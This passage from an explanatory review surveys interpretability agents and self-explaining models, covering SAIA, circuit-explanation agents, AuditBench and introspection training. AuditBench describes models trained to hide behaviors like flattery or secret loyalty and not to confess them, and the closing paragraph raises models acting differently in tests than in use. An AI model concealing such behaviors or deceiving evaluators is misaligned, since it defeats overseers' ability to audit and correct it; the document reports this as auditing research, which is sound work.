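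On these detectors, SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores of new images better with each round, and better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. This measure is close to the one SAIA uses to check its own descriptions, so some improvement is expected. But SAIA still scored higher when the team ran ten MAIA-style agents and kept the description that did best on the same measure. Revising after a failed prediction therefore seems to work better than making many separate attempts.

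The gap was largest on ten extra detectors that relied on two attributes. When a detector needed both (a wooden bench on a beach), SAIA found both in four of five cases and MAIA in none. When either was enough, SAIA found both in one of five cases and MAIA in none. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent stops looking once it has found one attribute. For the detector of benches that are wooden or on a beach, SAIA answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which sounds plausible but mixes the two attributes.

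SAIA also examined two widely used models. It reported that CLIP, which matches images with text, relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists. YOLOv8, an object detector the team tested for self-driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favored certain angles for people on bikes. The team then checked the findings on real photographs. These are the average scores with and without the attribute:

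| Model and concept | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | .22 / .17 | .25 / .23 |
| CLIP, scientist | .22 / .16 | .21 / .17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | .27 / .21 | .21 / .20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | .35 / .32 | .18 / .03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | .54 / .33 | .49 / .07 |

All five differences are in the expected direction, but those for teachers and wine glasses nearly disappear in real photographs. The pedestrian difference is much larger and would be worrying in a car's vision system. However, it could be partly due to other differences between the photographs, since pedestrians may also be smaller or further away in those without a crosswalk.

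SAIA did worse on detectors with unexpected preferences, such as one that responds more strongly to suits worn by women. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's prior beliefs, which can still cause confirmation bias. They leave it to people to decide whether a detector's reliance on an attribute is harmful.

### Explaining circuits in language models

By 2026 the group had an agent doing harder work and had become more skeptical about how to grade it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, including Andreas, studied circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). A circuit is a set of components inside a model that together carry out one task. Most of the components here are attention heads, which copy information from some earlier tokens to the current position.

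The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "After Mary and John got to the shop, John handed some juice to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In the published explanation, some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others direct attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

Haklay and colleagues took six published analyses like this one, including a second analysis of the same task in another model. For each analysis, they gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components and asked it to explain each one. The agent could write its own sentences and use them to see which tokens a head attends to, decode a head's output into words (the "logit lens"), and run activation patching. A separate call to Claude then grouped the components by function.

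One of the heads, head 9 in layer 9, was a name mover. The agent saw that at the final "to", this head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything, and that its output strongly favored that person's name. The agent proposed five explanations, then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, and later replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients of actions, which is close to the published role. It also remarked that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense", though no experiment had shown this.

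GPT-5 judged whether each explanation matched the published one. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a one-shot baseline, in which Claude wrote its answer from a fixed batch of results. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, which is a lot of extra work for no clear gain. Haklay and colleagues argue that the agent is better at testing whether its hypothesis holds on new sentences, and that comparing final answers misses this. That may be true, but better testing should eventually lead to better answers, and on these tasks it didn't do so consistently.

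### Why published answers make a poor answer key

The published explanations may be wrong. According to an earlier analysis, head 6 in layer 2 of the model Pythia-160M is a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary text excerpts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still be right for the sentences in the original task, but then it describes what the head does in one setting, and an agent that disagrees isn't necessarily mistaken.

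Memorization is an even bigger problem. When asked directly, without running experiments, Claude correctly placed at least 16 of the 18 heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit and described what they do. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. This wasn't apparent from the agent's runs, in which Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still got some heads wrong. For a task with objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but guessed an algorithm much like it. A high score could therefore come from experiments, memory or a good guess.

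To separate these, the team spoiled the evidence. They shuffled the results of each experiment and mixed them with the real ones:

result shown = (1 − w) × real result + w × shuffled result

Adding noise to the results substantially reduced accuracy once w went above 0.7, for both the agent and the one-shot baseline. This suggests that Claude wasn't only reciting the circuit from memory, since noise would then hardly matter. Memory may still have played a part, because accuracy barely changed at lower levels of noise. Claude may have identified the circuit despite the noise, or it may have needed only a hint of the pattern to remember the rest.

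### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, then swapping them should barely change what the model predicts. Each head has one set of weights that decides where it looks and another that decides what it copies. The team swapped each set separately and measured how far the model's prediction of the next token moved (the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if nothing changes):

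distance between two heads = (movement after swapping where they look + movement after swapping what they copy) / 2

They then scored each grouping of the heads by its average silhouette. A head's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. An average near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a negative average means that heads tend to be closer to some other group than to their own.

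| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −.28 | .21 | .03 | −.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −.24 | .10 | .07 | .00 |
| Acronyms | −.18 | .16 | −.02 | .00 |
| Colored objects | −.28 | .02 | .01 | .02 |
| Objects in boxes | −.24 | .17 | −.13 | −.09 |

The experts' groups always score higher than random ones, so the measure detects a real difference. The agent's groups score between the two, and clearly beat the one-shot baseline only on the two indirect-object tasks. Scores varied a lot between runs, and on the first task the best one-shot run scored .21, as high as the experts.

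But even the experts' grouping scores only .02 on colored objects, and in Pythia-160M the measure is almost unrelated to how well a grouping matches theirs. It covers only attention heads, and it scores the groups but not their descriptions, so an agent could put all the name movers together and wrongly describe them as heads that count commas without lowering its score. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they raise.

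### Do internal tools help agents?

Looking inside a model takes more access and effort than talking to it, so it should reveal things to an agent that conversation can't. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), working at Anthropic and elsewhere, independently of the MIT group, tested this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

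The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text. The next two best tools also collected many varied responses, and none of these tools examined the model's internals.

Internal tools helped on one kind of target, models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received only the weaker training against confessing. On these, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference on targets that had learned from example conversations. The logit lens, which Haklay's agent also used, helped little on any kind of target. One tool meant to push the model toward honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

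Some of the tools gave accurate hints when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the agent didn't do better with them. It used the tools too little, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis, and better tools alone won't fix these problems. GPT-4 had a similar problem on FIND, where it had the right numbers but put a curve's drop in the wrong place.

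*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include Belinda Li, reports a similar finding from another experiment, that current internal tools do not give interpretability agents clear gains. However, guessing a hidden behavior suits conversation because the behavior eventually shows up in what the model writes, but asking the model questions can't reveal which attention head copies a name.

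*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that it is unclear how far results on planted behaviors apply to behaviors that arise in ordinary training. In AuditBench, the training method alone made a large difference to the results. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviors learned from documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess.

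## Training models to explain themselves, 2025 and 2026

An agent like MAIA has to run new experiments for every component it explains. In the blog post *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) argues that such agents often just move the work of searching from a person to a machine. (The post's header is dated 2024, but its citation is dated February 2026, and it discusses papers from late 2025.) The alternative is to run the experiments on a sample of cases and train a language model to predict the results. This explainer model can then answer questions about new cases directly.

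MILAN's captioner already worked a little like this, but it learned from human descriptions and took only images as input. After MIT, Schwettmann joined Transluce, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as an interpretability startup. There, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), with Schwettmann as last author, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A fine-tuned explainer of the same size can write these descriptions cheaply, and they scored about as well as a human expert's. The scoring was automated, so it may share some of the weaknesses of GPT-4's scores for GPT-2 XL.

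In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn to explain itself, and whether it would do so better than another model could explain it. Andreas is the last author, and the first version came out in November 2025.

### Three kinds of question

One kind of question asks what a feature responds to. At each layer, Llama-3.1-8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. A concept often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of these numbers, instead of to any single one. If h is the list for some token and v is the direction, then

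activation of v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

Bau and colleagues found that random combinations of AlexNet's neurons were less interpretable than the neurons themselves. A sparse autoencoder instead learns which directions to use. It builds a long dictionary of directions, a few of which add up to any given activation. Li's team used a public dictionary with 32 times as many directions as there are numbers in an activation. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the explainer should answer "city names". The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models have described the directions based on their exemplars.

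In the next kind, the explainer has to predict the effect of activation patching. Given "Paris is the capital of" and a list of options, the target model should answer "France". The researchers replaced its activations at one token, over a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what.

For the last kind, they added hints such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions. The explainer has to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the answer would then be.

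A language model normally turns each token of its prompt into a vector before the first layer. Li's team gave the explainer an internal vector from the target model by putting it in place of one of these token vectors, so that the prompt reads roughly "What does [vector] mean at layer 12?" If the two models use vectors of different lengths, a linear map learned during training converts the target's vector to the explainer's length. Hint questions are ordinary text and need no inserted vector.

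### How well the explainers did

These results are for features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first score measures how closely a description matches the Neuronpedia label, according to a judge model. The second measures how well a description predicts where whole activations from web text occur. The explainers never saw these activations in training. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Explainer | Match with label | Whole activations | Similarity to target |
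|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | – |

Training clearly helps, and the explainer does more than copy the label of a similar feature. It also needs fairly little data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. The untrained model's figures are slightly inflated because they use the best of five attempts.

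The labels are noisy. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and found that only about 27 were real mistakes by the explainer. In about 43 cases, the label was poor. For example, Neuronpedia describes one feature as technical terms about computation, but the feature fires on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. The researchers didn't check high-scoring descriptions this way, and some of those may match a wrong label.

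### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Li and colleagues use "privileged access" to mean that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it. To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain themselves and each other. The figures are the percentage of answers that were exactly right:

| Target | Explainer | Patching | Hints |
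|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model explains itself better than the other model explains it, so the result can't simply be due to one model being the better explainer. But it could have a less interesting cause than self-knowledge.

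On features, Llama-3-8B does as well as the target, and its activations are nearly the same. Llama-3.1-70B is far larger but does slightly worse at matching the labels and about a third worse on whole activations. Its scores were lower still when the researchers didn't first align its activations with the target's. The differences seem to depend on whether the explainer already uses the same internal "coordinates" as the target, which is also Li and colleagues' explanation. In a repeat with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the chat-tuned version of the model beat the target by 57 to 43, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis.

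On patching, the explainer may depend little on the vector. When the team trained Qwen without it, the score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still higher than Llama's score with the vector. So most of Qwen's advantage seems to come from being able to predict how a model like itself completes such sentences.

The hint experiment is the strongest evidence for privileged access, since the gap is 25 points and there is no vector to translate. However, an explainer can do well here by answering the exam question again while ignoring the hint, and Qwen will agree with Qwen more often than Llama does. Li's blog post addresses this with a stricter definition, which requires the other model to have access to the target's inputs and outputs and an equal amount of computation. Llama couldn't run Qwen on the question without the hint, so the experiment doesn't meet that standard. It would also help to test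 a close relative of Qwen on hints, which the team didn't do.

Why the explainer works affects how far the results will extend, because re-answering a question won't reveal much about behavior the model can't easily reproduce. This may not matter to someone who just wants explanations.

### Explanations that keep up with behavior

In these experiments, the target model stayed fixed while a copy of it learned to explain it. When a model is trained to explain itself, the training also changes its behavior, so the labels then describe an older version of the model. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), including Andreas and Belinda Li, studied how this affects the model's explanations.

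They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks. One used exam hints again. In another, the model judged whether people in Reddit stories had behaved badly, and had to predict whether its verdict would change without a certain system prompt. In the third, it had to predict whether its decision to refuse a request depended on the user's stated role, such as being a sex-education teacher. The labels always came from the original model, and the training minimized

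loss = error on the explanations + λ × drift in behavior

where the drift (the KL divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets how much that counts. Even with this penalty, behavior on the hint task still changed in about a fifth of cases.

Where the old and new explanations differed, the model gave the new one 79% of the time on hints, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals, even though the labels describe its old behavior. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the model described its old behavior better. With the penalty, they also found introspective coupling on hints in four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

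The new behavior might just have been easier to describe. To check, the team trained a fresh copy of Qwen on explanations of the new behavior. That copy matched those explanations 78.5% of the time, no better than the first model had matched the old ones, so this doesn't seem to be the reason.

A more likely reason is that the model learns to explain its answers with the same machinery that produces them, so a change in one carries over to the other. Some evidence supports this. When the team patched activations in the trained model, the effects on its answer and on its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original. However, the explanation has to state what the answer would be without the hint, and the team found a clear link for that answer in only one of the two patching directions.

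### When the coupling appears

Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to stay close enough to the model's current behavior during training. In one experiment they rewrote the labels at every step so that a chosen share were correct for the current model and the rest were wrong. The coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor for both old and new behavior.

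The 70% figure probably isn't a general threshold. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama's behavior, which agree with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. The coupling still appeared, though the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of itself fell from 88% to 69%. The two experiments used different learning rates (how much the model changes at each step), and the wrong labels in the first were random, whereas Llama's follow a pattern. A higher learning rate made the model drift further from its labels but strengthened the coupling, the opposite of what their hypothesis predicts. They call this an open problem.

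One test used invented exam questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The team taught the model answers to these questions without showing it explanations for them. The model then correctly predicted how a hint would affect its answers 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on new nonsense questions. A model without the nonsense training predicted these answers only at chance. Explanations also still matched the models' behavior when the team mixed in more realistic training data, including warm, empathetic conversations of a kind that makes models more likely to flatter users. This could help developers notice side effects of training, although each model learned to answer only one type of question.

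### Evidence against privileged access

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* reported a test on more varied behavior. An agent looked through a model's responses to real users for anything odd and edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behavior.

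They used Qwen3-8B and the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each on about 24,000 claims about itself and the same number about the other. Neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the targets and saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models.

The hint task is much narrower than this one. Its cue is always the same kind of sentence, its answer is one of four letters, and the model can work out the answer by redoing the question. Here the cause could be anything in a long conversation, and the model has to judge whether an edit would make a behavior much more or less common. The paper suggests that privileged access may be fragile, or that on such a broad task both models were still learning the target's general tendencies and would need more data before any advantage appeared. It also mentions an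 earlier study of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B that found no privileged access even on hints.

When the researchers trained models to explain their behavior in free text, the explanations helped weaker models predict what the target model would do, but they misled stronger models because they were specific, confident and often wrong. This result may matter more in practice, because users will want free text and nearly all the successes in this line of work concern answers with a fixed format.

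In 2025, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had raised a related objection to methods in which one model, the interpreter, puts another's activations into words (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026). On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama scored .64 on average from the text alone, as did the best method that read activations. The researchers then taught a target model facts about invented people, and neither method they tested could recover any of those facts. When they instead taught the facts only to the interpreter, it often reported them anyway, describing its own knowledge rather than the target's.

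This critique applies only partly to the explainers that Belinda Li's team trained. Their feature task gives the explainer a vector and no text to guess from. The patching task does include the text, and Qwen scored high on it without the vector, as one would expect from the critique.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a training method that needs no labels. One copy of a model describes an activation, another rebuilds the activation from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstructions. The method raised an auditor's success rate at finding a planted motive from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. However, the descriptions sometimes include invented details, and the method did not help on the prompt-editing test in *Would this change your answer?*

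### Belinda Li's case, and what is missing

Li, who thanks Andreas among others for feedback on the post, compares interpretability today with language models before ChatGPT. Those models existed, but most people couldn't use them until they had a chat interface. If a medical model diagnoses acid reflux, a doctor should be able to ask it what led to that answer and get a true reply, without a specialist and a sparse autoencoder. Li also hopes that a model with several such skills could combine them to answer questions nobody trained it on.

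Part of the argument is true by definition, because Li counts a method as introspective only if it beats outside explainers given the same resources. The post acknowledges that it is still unknown whether such methods exist for the explanations people need. Li expects that they do, because a model has direct access to its own computations, but the prompt-editing results give reason to doubt this.

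The post lists four groups of open problems, one of which is supervision. Labels go out of date as the model changes, and replacing them means running the experiments again. Introspective coupling partly solves this, since old labels can be good enough, at least for simple questions and with a penalty on drift. Li also worries that many examples are too easy to teach introspection, which introspective coupling doesn't address. Anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". Guo and colleagues had a similar problem with refusals. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, it can score well by always predicting no change.

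Nobody in the group has shown that training on one kind of question, such as describing features, helps with another, such as patching. The best evidence of transfer comes from *Would this change your answer?*, where training on varied edits improved predictions about hints that the models had not been trained on. Li also asks whether learning to explain makes a model worse at other tasks. In two of the models Guo and colleagues tested, most benchmark scores changed by only a couple of points, but one model lost about five points on math problems and nearly seven on a test of truthfulness.

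The remaining two questions are what makes an explanation useful to people and what happens inside a model when it introspects. Naming the exact neuron behind an answer won't help most users, but a more general explanation may be less faithful. Li suggests testing whether explanations improve decisions in medicine or law, which is close to the "ultimate test" Andreas described in 2022. The patching correlations are a first step toward answering the second question.

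Li would also like to train in the opposite direction, so that a model's behavior comes to match what it says about itself. For example, a model that learns to say it ignores users' suggestions when making a diagnosis should then start ignoring them. Itamar Pres, Li, Andreas and six others published a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, whose title calls for training of this general kind. A model can be consistent without behaving well, for instance if it flatters users and admits it.

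Li and colleagues warn that better explanations could lead people to trust models too much. They write that self-descriptions "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios". They also worry that a model that better understands itself and its situation may be more capable of deception, for example by acting differently in tests than in use. Guo and colleagues add that nobody knows whether trained explanations would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive.
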